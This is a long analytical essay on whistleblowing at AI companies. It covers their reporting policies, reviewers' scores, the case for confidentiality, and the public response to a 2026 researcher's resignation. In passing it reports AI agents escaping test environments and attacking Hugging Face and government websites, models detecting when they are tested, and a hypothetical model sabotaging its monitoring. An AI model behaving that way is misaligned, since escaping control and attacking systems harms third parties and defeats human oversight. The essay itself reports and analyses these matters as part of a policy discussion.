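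Whistleblowers rarely seem to start with the press. James Ball, a journalist who has worked with many of them, writes in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that they usually raise concerns informally, then try an official channel before they approach the media. *AI Companies*, a campaign page from Koch's organisation, AIWI, cites a US government report in which three-quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards had first tried to resolve the problem internally. But most of these people had no promise that they could publish without punishment, and some might go public sooner if they had one.

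Mowshowitz supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. He argued that in an extreme case an employee should break the rules and accept the consequences, though he thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist her. Under his approach, Lena might lose her job but not her savings. That would discourage careless leaks, but it would also favour employees who can afford to be out of work, and they may not be the ones with the most important evidence.

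### How the companies answered

No company has publicly adopted all four principles as written, and none is known to have accepted the fourth. The most progress has been on the first.

OpenAI told Android Authority on the day of the letter that it valued debate and had dropped its non-disparagement clauses (*AI insiders call for for industry safety and whistleblower protection*, 2024). It pointed to an anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders, and warned that disclosures could reach "bad actors". The hotline had opened in April, before four current employees signed the letter anonymously.

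OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and revised it in January 2026. The current *Raising Concerns Policy*, from OpenAI (2026), covers AI safety concerns as well as misconduct, and forbids retaliation against people who raise them in good faith. It also lets staff report to regulators, Congress and other authorities without telling the company. This meets a good part of the second principle, but there are gaps:

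- Anonymous reports go to OpenAI's compliance team, which decides whether a safety concern should reach the board's committee.
- The policy offers no route to an independent organisation.
- Its general definition of who is covered does not mention former employees, though an appendix for the European Union does.
- It says that OpenAI cannot identify anonymous reporters from the hotline's data, but does not explain how they could verify this.

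The policy does much less for the third principle. It encourages debate inside the company, but lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct that staff should report. The only passage about going public with a concern is in the EU appendix, which describes the limited circumstances in which European law may protect someone who does so. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) comes close to refusing the fourth principle. Current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, and the company cites national security as a reason.

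Anthropic came closest to adopting the first principle when it retreated from non-disparagement terms in July 2024, but it has only partly met the second. In December 2025 it published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that employees can report anonymously through an outside provider's system, but reports go to the company's own Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president if they concern that officer. This channel covers only breaches of the company's own rules, so an employee who thinks the rules are too weak would have to go elsewhere. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes a general forum for safety concerns.

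Google declined to comment on the letter when the New York Times asked. Neither its parent company, Alphabet, nor Meta answered Transformer's later questions about their approach to whistleblowing. In December 2025, AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published no whistleblowing policy or only fragments of one. xAI had told the Future of Life Institute that it had a policy but kept it private, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

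Employees may distrust a policy even if their company publishes it. Many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know about or understand their company's system, and some suspected that a report would be useless or even a trap. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and people who distrust their employer may have been more willing to take part.

The companies' record on legislation is mixed too. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws that contained whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic openly supported SB 53, which also protects some AI whistleblowers.

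### What the signatories did next

Some signatories turned from asking companies for promises to seeking help from lawyers and lawmakers. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, agreed to represent Kokotajlo and other OpenAI employees for free. By mid-June 2024 he was representing 15 former employees, and he told Gazetteer SF that they were considering every legal option, including a lawsuit and new legislation.

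That August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were still there. He had refused to sign exit papers that classified this kind of specific claim about the company's priorities as proprietary.

In the same month, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) urged California to pass SB 1047, an AI safety bill with whistleblower protections, and accused OpenAI of fearmongering in its opposition to the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which covered fewer kinds of workers and set a stricter standard for protected disclosures. Hilton and Kokotajlo also joined a campaign against OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional business. The campaign's letter to the state attorneys general, which Fortune reported, relied partly on OpenAI's certificate of incorporation.

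In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, repeated the letter's central premise to the company's oversight bodies. People who work on safety "see risks before anyone else", they wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Later that month, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

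## The case for confidentiality and internal reporting

AI companies ask an employee who sees a danger to tell colleagues first, then a compliance team or an anonymous hotline, and a government agency if she thinks it necessary. They ask her not to publish confidential information. They have better reasons for this than avoiding embarrassment, and some people who worry about AI share those reasons, as Joshua Achiam's objections to the 2024 letter show.

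### Trade secrets and security

Suppose a company pays for a year of failed experiments and then finds a training method that halves the cost of a model. If an employee posts the method, every rival gets it for free, and investors have less reason to fund more experiments or the safety testing that the same money supports. People who fear AI have another reason to oppose such leaks. A method leaked from a more careful company would also help xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all failed when seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

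This argument applies to training methods, designs and business plans, but not to the number of trials in the example of Lena, the hypothetical safety tester, because that number wouldn't help a rival.

Security is a stronger reason for secrecy, because publishing evidence of a danger can sometimes cause harm. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them, in some runs for under $50. A full list of those flaws would have been very convincing evidence of what the model could do, but criminals could also have used it to attack software until its makers had fixed the flaws.

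The same applies to a company's own defences. Anthropic (2026) describes plans for decoys, including fake model weights, on the page where it records changes to its safety policy, but leaves out details that would help an attacker. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model. An employee who revealed which files were fake would make the decoys useless.

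Companies also can't rely on technical barriers alone to prevent leaks by their own staff. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that its main security standard at the time had to withstand. A company depends partly on such people keeping their promises. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that without government help it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing model weights. A company in that position has good reason to be strict about what information leaves the company.

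An attacker could not learn from Lena's number how to switch off the monitoring, but might conclude that the monitoring was worth attacking. The company could address that risk by fixing the weakness first and then letting her publish. So the security argument often supports a delay, but it supports permanent secrecy only for details that stay useful to attackers.

### Candour, context and outside access

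An employee who expects strangers to read her risk assessment may soften it, writing "testing identified no significant concerns" instead of "I think this model might sabotage its successor, and our tests would probably miss it". Her managers would then decide with worse information, and the public would gain nothing, because a leaked copy would not contain her warning.

That is plausible, and Anthropic's practice gives it some support. The company prepared a report on the risk that its Opus 4.6 model would commit sabotage, then published what it called an external-facing version. But Anthropic has admitted failings in public. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. This shows that staff can record a mistake, and the company can later publish it, without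 staff ceasing to be candid, though these failings were too small to show how open the company would be about a serious one. Protecting the author's name may matter more than hiding the finding. NASA, for example, removes names from the aviation safety reports it collects, then publishes the lessons.

An employee may also misunderstand what she has seen. Suppose that, unknown to Lena, another team had deliberately trained the model to attack its monitoring so that they could practise catching it. Her conclusion would be wrong even though her count was accurate. If she posted her findings, the company could explain the exercise, but many readers would never see the explanation and others wouldn't believe it. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the assessment of safety concerns a "high context endeavor" that usually belongs in ordinary discussions between colleagues.

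This is a good reason for Lena to ask around before she publishes, but not to stay silent if nobody can give her an innocent explanation. She might also get advice without disclosing anything secret. The whistleblower group AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion that lets insiders anonymously question independent experts, according to its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). An expert who knows only the outline of a case may miss the same context that Lena missed.

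Finally, confidentiality can give outsiders access to more information. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, prototype versions of its safeguards and unpublished material, including the design of its monitoring system and the written reasoning of the monitoring models. This allowed the British testers to look for weaknesses more thoroughly. A company would be foolish to share such material without an agreement on what the testers may reveal.

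These agreements can still produce public evidence. METR, an independent testing organisation, needed OpenAI's approval to publish findings from before a model's release, and it reported that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions or tone. Google DeepMind keeps more control, because it writes its own summary of what outside testers found and decides what to include. The argument from access therefore justifies rules about who may share what with assessors, which was at issue when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. But a rule that gives the company the final decision on publication weakens the evidence that is published.

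### Why these arguments don't justify a ban on criticism

These arguments all concern keeping information confidential. They do not apply to a former employee who calls her old company reckless and cites only its public record, because she does not reveal a training method, expose a weakness or break an agreement with an assessor.

The worry that the public will misunderstand an insider's criticism comes closest to justifying a non-disparagement clause. People give an insider's opinion extra weight because they assume she knows something, but what she knows may be incomplete and misleading. However, the company has the rest of the information and can answer her in public, so a lifelong ban is a far broader restriction than preventing a misunderstanding requires.

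A better defence of non-disparagement terms, though it has little to do with AI, is that two sides in a bitter dispute may both want it to end, and each may promise to stop attacking the other. In its response to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) survey, OpenAI said it now uses non-disparagement terms only in such mutual agreements. Such an agreement seems reasonable if it makes an exception for safety concerns and both sides had a real choice. This defence does not justify a clause that a company asks every departing employee to sign.

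Non-disparagement agreements can still restrict what former employees say. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy, on the ground that she had broken the agreement she signed when she left. According to the Future of Life Institute, the ruling bars her from promoting her memoir, *Careless People*, or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The book is still available, but she can't easily defend it in public.

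### The internal channels in 2026

Confidentiality is safe for the public only if internal reporting channels work well, because they replace public warnings. Companies differ in how much they disclose about their channels.

| Company | Who receives a report | Can the reporter verify that she is anonymous? | Who can overrule management? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The compliance team, which also manages the hotline | No. OpenAI promises that it can't reach identifying data | Unclear. Compliance may pass a concern to a board committee |
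| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer | Partly. She can use an outside platform from her own device | Nobody named for individual reports |
| Google DeepMind | Several channels listed in Google's code of conduct | No. The detailed policy is private | Unclear |
| Meta | Under a planned AI procedure, a governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk | No public details | Nobody named |
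| xAI | The legal or HR department, or a manager | No. xAI specifies no technical protection | Not public |

OpenAI has published the most detail, and its policy treats misconduct and AI safety concerns quite differently. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30. An investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. For safety concerns, the policy includes neither deadline, and OpenAI promises only to tell the employee when the review is over.

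The review of a safety concern also has a narrower aim, which is to establish whether "the right decision makers" have decided, or are deciding, on the basis of enough information. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. Lena could therefore be right that the monitoring is too weak and still be told, correctly, that the appropriate managers had considered the matter and gone ahead. OpenAI warns its staff that some concerns will not be resolved to their "complete satisfaction", because people can disagree about safety in good faith.

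A company couldn't function if every researcher who lost an argument could reopen it. But if the senior managers are the problem, a review of whether they made the decision is a weak check. Compliance may refer a concern to OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can override that group, a power the Future of Life Institute wants them to lose. The board's safety committee sits above management, but the policy doesn't describe a way for employees to appeal to the committee directly.

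According to a member of Anthropic's staff, current and former employees can report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy through an anonymous form. They can open it from a personal device, and they receive a random password that lets them return to read replies. This gives them some control over what they reveal, though they must still trust the outside provider. In an update published in March 2026, Anthropic added more channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something counts as a breach. That should help people who are unsure, as most people with a concern probably are.

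Anthropic also has a body outside ordinary management, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's published risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic does not describe this power as a way to appeal the handling of an employee's complaint.

Meta's general whistleblower policy is available to the people it covers but not to the public. In mid-2026, Meta was still developing its procedure for reporting AI concerns. That procedure would cover breaches of Meta's safety framework and serious dangers that break no rule, but reports would go no further than Meta's own executives. The Future of Life Institute did not rate Microsoft.

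Weak checks on management are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies, including Microsoft, against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and the highest was Anthropic's 75%. Microsoft scored 25% because it mentioned a similar role without describing it. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The frameworks were often unclear about who had the final say or a veto. The scores cover only what companies had put in writing, so a company may have better checks than it documents, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

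### How reviewers have scored the channels

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, rates whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items. It took most of the items from an international standard (ISO 37002), the EU's whistleblowing directive and International Chamber of Commerce guidelines, and added some specific to AI. It groups the items under five headings, and the totals are consistent with giving each heading equal weight. The earlier scores come from the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

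| Company | Late 2025 | July 2026 | Main basis for the 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | Published policy |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 | Answers to the institute's survey |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | Published policy |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | Published harassment policy and survey answers |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | Survey answers from 2025 |

The differences among the top three mean very little. Google ranked above OpenAI without publishing a policy, largely because of its own description of one. It received 10 out of 10 for protecting employees who responsibly go to the media when other routes have failed. OpenAI received 5 on the same item and Anthropic 0, although both had scored 10 in late 2025. Reviewers can find more faults in a policy when a company publishes its exact wording.

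The survey answers deserve some suspicion. The institute asked whether companies protect disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups when internal channels fail. In the late 2025 survey, OpenAI chose the option for full protection, but its added note mentioned only government agencies.

At least one score looks like a mistake. OpenAI's score on whether anonymous reporters and investigators can write to each other fell from 10 to 0 in July 2026, but according to its current policy, the hotline allows this.

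AIWI instead compared OpenAI's 2024 policy with the EU directive and with principles from Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation. It also consulted specialists, including the academic who convened the group behind ISO 37002. It then found that the 2026 version wholly or partly met eight of its 13 recommendations. AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier company's, whereas the institute's scores put OpenAI third. AIWI had discussed its findings with OpenAI's leaders, but OpenAI told it that the revision was already under way, so AIWI can't take much credit for the changes.

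AIWI remains worried about independence. OpenAI doesn't explain how separate its compliance team is from its lawyers and executives, and it offers no appeal. AIWI also quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, that company lawyers who receive a complaint must act in the company's interest, not the whistleblower's.

Both reviewers mostly assess what companies promise. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this in calling Meta's policy scores reasonable but undermined by how the company treats critics. It suggests an anonymous staff survey as a better test of a company's culture, in which at least 70% should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

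### What reaches people outside the company

The main objection to relying on internal reporting is that it cannot inform anyone outside the accused company, even when it works well. Suppose Lena reports her finding, the compliance team takes it seriously and the company repairs the monitoring. The danger is smaller, but scientists working on the same problem elsewhere have learned nothing, and lawmakers deciding whether to require such monitoring still don't know that it failed. If the company rejects her report, outsiders don't know about the disagreement either.

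The companies answer that internal channels are only one part of the system, because staff may also report to outside authorities, as OpenAI tells its employees. Some of these routes now have a basis in statute. But a regulator who receives confidential evidence may keep it confidential, as the public silence since the 2024 complaint to the SEC shows. Reporting to a regulator can therefore lead to enforcement without giving scientists any evidence to examine.

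Anthropic's more ambitious answer is to publish the evidence itself. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company puts its risk reports online, redacted to protect matters such as training methods, and aims to have credible outside parties review them. A published report gives an insider specific claims to check. If Lena's company published a claim that its monitoring had worked in every trial, she could report the contradiction without having to decide how much the public should know. The Future of Life Institute gives Anthropic and Google full marks for protecting employees who report that their company has deceived outside testers, regulators or the public, and gives OpenAI 2 out of 10.

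The approach has two weak points. First, Anthropic decides what its reports contain and can change the rules behind them, as it did four times between February and May 2026, although it publishes a log of the changes that lets readers see when a commitment has weakened. Second, an outside reviewer who reads only the company's report may never hear from employees who disagree with it. Letting reviewers speak privately to staff would help, without making trade secrets public.

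Experts seem to want information to leave the companies by several routes. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 specialists which measures would reduce four kinds of serious risk. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that companies should share reports of incidents, near-misses and security threats with the relevant parties, and 66% to 75% favoured whistleblower protections. Support was thus slightly higher for controlled sharing, which the companies also favour. However, the respondents were judging well-run versions of each measure, and only about 8% of them worked in industry.

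Hastings-Woodhouse considers what safeguards would suit a single AGI project run by the US government, which would be even more secretive than an AI company. She proposes a dissent channel that requires concerns to be resolved, not just recorded. A representative would argue the case for dissenters who want to stay anonymous, since they can't easily attend meetings and answer questions themselves. She also wants a board of technical experts with legal power to block important decisions. She based these ideas partly on interviews with specialists, and nobody has tested them in an AI company.

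AI companies could start by publishing how many safety concerns they received, how many reached the board and how many changed a decision. Rivals and attackers would learn nothing useful from these figures. In 2025 the appeal *Call on AI companies* complained that no major AI company published figures on how well its reporting channels worked, although many firms in other industries do. A year later, all nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index scored zero for measuring outcomes.

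## The case that insiders already speak and the obstacle is disbelief

Supporters of a right to warn and defenders of confidentiality agree that contracts keep some warnings inside AI companies, but disagree about whether they should. A third view is that contracts no longer stop insiders from warning the public. Insiders now speak out often, under their own names and sometimes while still employed. In July 2026, for instance, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). On this view, people hear the warnings but don't believe them, and looser contracts would do little to change that.

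The best evidence for this view is the public response to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September. Few employees have reached a larger audience, yet much of it remained unconvinced.

### Seven posts on X

Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of making a model, in which it learns general abilities from an enormous amount of data. On the evening of 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned that day, and gave his reasons in a thread of seven posts.

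Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that is far more capable than people and can build its own successors. He said the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He wrote that executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear in private.

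He also tried to explain why they carry on. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes, while those at Anthropic had, but believed that no rival would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not take on its own. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies, but thought that preventing a global race might require something as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions.

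Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under. Some summaries made this sound like an accusation of fraud, but as Stanciuc points out, Coxon did not call either company's work fake.

The first post had 115 million views by the next day. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million on 13 September, against about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. X can count the same person more than once, so fewer people than that saw it. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared, which suggests that he had spoken to the paper in advance. Seeking publicity is normal and has no bearing on whether his message is true, but it makes the view count a poorer measure of spontaneous interest.

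### What he gave up and what he kept

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This makes him a more credible witness against the company than someone whose savings depend on its share price.

He kept his OpenAI equity, however, so he still had a financial interest in the industry. It's hard to say which way that interest would have pushed him. A ban on more capable models would probably have lowered the value of his stake, while public belief that OpenAI was building something immensely powerful might have raised it.

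Coxon's OpenAI equity is also relevant to the dispute over contracts. Under the exit terms OpenAI used until 2024, a former employee who called the company irresponsible risked losing equity she had already earned. Coxon made that criticism in front of a huge audience while holding OpenAI equity, and apparently expected to keep it. This fits the claim that the threat deters people much less than it used to, though one case can't show that nobody still fears the company.

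### The colleagues who agreed

Four current OpenAI employees had signed the 2024 letter anonymously. In 2026 people with senior jobs at Anthropic backed Coxon under their own names.

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Marks also said "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". An anonymous staff survey could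 test that claim if the companies published the results.

Shortly before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI. On 13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", paddo reports.

The headlines obscured differences between the statements. Coxon's "end of the decade" was about four years away, whereas Hubinger's estimate covered ten years. Hubinger's estimate was also a personal judgement, and he did not publish a calculation that others could repeat.

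Still, these posts are strong evidence that Anthropic's staff are allowed to discuss catastrophe in public, but weaker evidence that they are allowed to criticise the company. Anthropic has warned of grave dangers from AI for years, and Hubinger's post was compatible with its general position that the risk is real and that it is better for careful people to be at the front of AI development. An employee who publicly accused a named manager of ignoring a test result would be taking a different kind of risk.

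### Whether he revealed anything new

Coxon does not appear to have disclosed any confidential finding. The only event he named in the thread was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which had been public since July.

| Coxon's claim | Was it already public? | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers believe their work could kill everyone this decade | Largely | Anyone who asks them |
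| Executives express more fear in private than in the press | Not in any detail | Only people who heard them |
| AI agents attacked Hugging Face | Yes | Both companies involved |
| Models know when someone is testing them (said to Axios) | Yes | Outside researchers, using released models |
| Companies under pressure to race will cut corners (said to Axios) | Yes, as an argument | Nobody yet, because it is a prediction |

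His claim about private fear is the closest to new. He gave no names, dates or quotations, so readers had to take his word for it until Hubinger and Marks spoke for themselves. Even the belief they confirmed was not much of a secret. Nolan recalls a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

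Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, thought the most important passage in Coxon's thread was about how people at the companies think. Coxon had worked at both companies, so he was in a good position to describe this, though presumably not for everyone there. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) saw less reason to trust such people outside their technical field, and he noted that Coxon had not explained how a superintelligent machine would wipe out humanity.

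That distinction seems right. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks are excellent witnesses to whether AI developers are sincerely frightened, but their sincerity helps only a little in judging whether the fear is justified, because people can be wrong about the future of their own field.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he worried that it would, because a company in a race may "skip steps in the oversight process". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing on. Fortune nevertheless ran a headline about his alarm at "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab". He had spent four months at Anthropic and, by his own account, had not seen the misconduct there that the headline might lead a reader to expect. His answer to Axios did not cover OpenAI, where he had worked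 for much longer.

### What followed the post

Members of Congress reacted within a day. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a broader response than earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff had drawn, including from lawmakers who are seldom forceful in debates about AI. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan committee on AI.

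Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens of members calling for action, most of them Democrats, but found little urgency among the leaders who decide what comes to a vote. The House had four working days left before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats were already talking about what they would do in 2027 if they won.

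The later events are easier to compare in order. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) includes most of them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Link to Coxon's post |
|---|---|---|
| 9–11 September | Dozens of members of Congress call for action | Direct; many were answering it |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promises to match his commitment | Possible, but Amodei gives other reasons |
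| 25–28 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, then withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | None shown; its agents had entered government websites |
| 29 September | President Trump and the heads of six companies sign a safety accord | None shown |
| During September | Republican senators block attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills | The alarm did not prevent it |
| 5 October | New York City Council hearing, with Coxon due to testify | Direct |

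The voluntary accord commits the companies that joined it to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The New York hearing concerned a package of local bills, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, had asked Coxon to appear alongside representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

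### What the post can be shown to have caused

Some coverage gave Coxon too much credit for what followed his resignation. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claims that his post united three senators with very different views on AI behind a single bill, which years of hearings had failed to do. This is apparently the bill that Senator Ted Cruz said that week he was working on with John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. But in July, well before the resignation, Thune said that he had spent "quite a while" on it. Coxon may have given Cruz a reason to discuss the bill on television, but he can't have prompted the work on it, which began before he resigned.

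Two California laws on independent AI evaluators and auditors are also poor evidence that the thread influenced policy. Governor Newsom signed them on 9 September, the day after the thread, but a governor can sign only what the legislature has already passed. The timing is a coincidence or, at most, the thread affected the signing ceremony.

It is harder to tell whether Coxon's resignation prompted Amodei's essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that two things had convinced him over the previous few months. One was that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer, and paddo identifies the other as the Hugging Face attack. Neither was Coxon's resignation. His stated reasons don't settle the matter, because a chief executive has a motive not to credit an employee who has just left in protest, and the public uproar may well have influenced when he published.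 But the essay contained a three-part plan for regulating the industry, and he seems unlikely to have changed his mind and worked out that plan in four days.

Amodei and Coxon also wanted different things. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reports that Amodei hoped slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" for alignment research. He said this did not mean halting model training, whereas Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban.

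The main rival explanation for all of this is the summer's break-outs, which gave people plenty of reasons besides a resignation to grow more worried about AI in September. OpenAI had not noticed its models working together to escape their test environment and attack Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta had reported break-outs of their own, and OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their evaluations before Coxon said anything. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident the day after his thread, and more disclosures followed throughout the month.

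Neither explanation works well alone. Leike and Sharma had given similar warnings without a comparable response, which suggests that the break-outs made people more willing to listen. But the break-outs and the July petition had been public for weeks before Coxon resigned, and Congress had not reacted on this scale. Most likely, the incidents made the warning believable, and Coxon, with Hubinger's blunt confirmation, gave lawmakers an occasion to respond. The approaching election, in which data centres were already a major issue, probably helped too.

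The post can fairly be credited with a wave of public statements and an invitation to a city council. Nobody has shown that it led to the accord or the companies' pauses, and it did not produce a federal law. In November, Amodei was still proposing principles for such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

### Marketing, panic or a "hoax"

Donald Trump, the most powerful person to reject such warnings, called them a "hoax" in September, according to Lau and colleagues. On 19 September he blamed his political opponents for rising concern about AI risk and data centres, and promised that his administration would not hinder the industry's growth. He signed the safety accord ten days later, so a politician can evidently see some advantage in a voluntary agreement without accepting the warnings.

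One senior Democrat in Congress told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who arrive with extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Others attacked his experience. The political analyst Ian Bremmer expressed surprise that Coxon had reached such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job" (quoted in Osterhout, 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*). Coxon says he spent four months at Anthropic, and Bremmer did not mention his years at OpenAI. Marcus, who thinks the prediction of extinction is absurd, corrected falsehoods about Coxon's career before criticising his argument.

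The security writer Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the claim "absolutely preposterous" and thought Coxon had absorbed it from the people around him. This is a fair worry about insiders in general. People who work long hours with colleagues who share a belief may become surer of it without learning anything new, so three employees who agree may not be three independent witnesses. In The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026), the engineer Bryan Cantrill compared the alarm to a panic he helped start as a student. He and some friends ran into a crowded computer room and announced that a virus was spreading, and people screamed and tore out cables. But Cantrill and his friends knew the virus was made up, and there is no sign that Coxon or Hubinger doubted what they wrote.

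Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about the end of the world as marketing, to make their products seem all-powerful. Marcus argues that a decade of such talk has made the leading companies richer, because investors "toss in billions more" each time. It's hard to separate that effect from ordinary enthusiasm for companies whose sales are growing quickly. Marketing is a poor explanation of Coxon's behaviour, because he gave up his Anthropic equity and asked his former colleagues to reconsider their work. It is more plausible for people who stayed, since Anthropic was weeks from a planned stock market listing. But a company that wanted to attract investors would be unlikely to choose to have its head of alignment science announce that it had no plan for controlling its future products.

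Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but concludes that the public should not trust him to decide how fast the industry goes, because his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Someone can hold this view and still believe every word of Coxon's thread. Some resistance to insiders' warnings is disagreement about what to do next rather than disbelief. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, similarly complained that Coxon had not told the public what to do.

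### Alarm without particulars

Supporters of a right to warn have a good reply to this. Coxon could say that he was frightened, but he may not have been free to publish the details that would have alarmed a sceptic. A pretraining researcher presumably knows a great deal about how quickly unreleased models are improving. Amodei gave that speed as his first reason for slowing down. As chief executive, he can authorise Anthropic to publish figures that support this claim, whereas Coxon would have needed the company's permission.

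Lena, the hypothetical safety tester, is in the same position, since she is allowed to publish her fears but not her trial count. On this account, confidentiality causes some of the disbelief, because it limits insiders to the kind of public statement that is easiest to dismiss.

The reply works better for some doubts than for others. Marcus wants to know how a superintelligent machine would get from hostile intentions to killing everyone. Company secrets are unlikely to answer that question, and anyone can attempt an answer from public material. Coxon's remark to Axios also weakens the reply. If he saw no compromise of safety at Anthropic, he may have had no damning details to withhold, at least on that subject.

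Specific evidence doesn't persuade everyone either. The summer's break-outs were specific events, and the victims could confirm some of them from their own systems, but Trump still spoke of a hoax. The break-outs nevertheless had more effect than general warnings had in the previous two years. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in the same week that its agents' visits to government websites came to light, and outsiders could investigate those visits.

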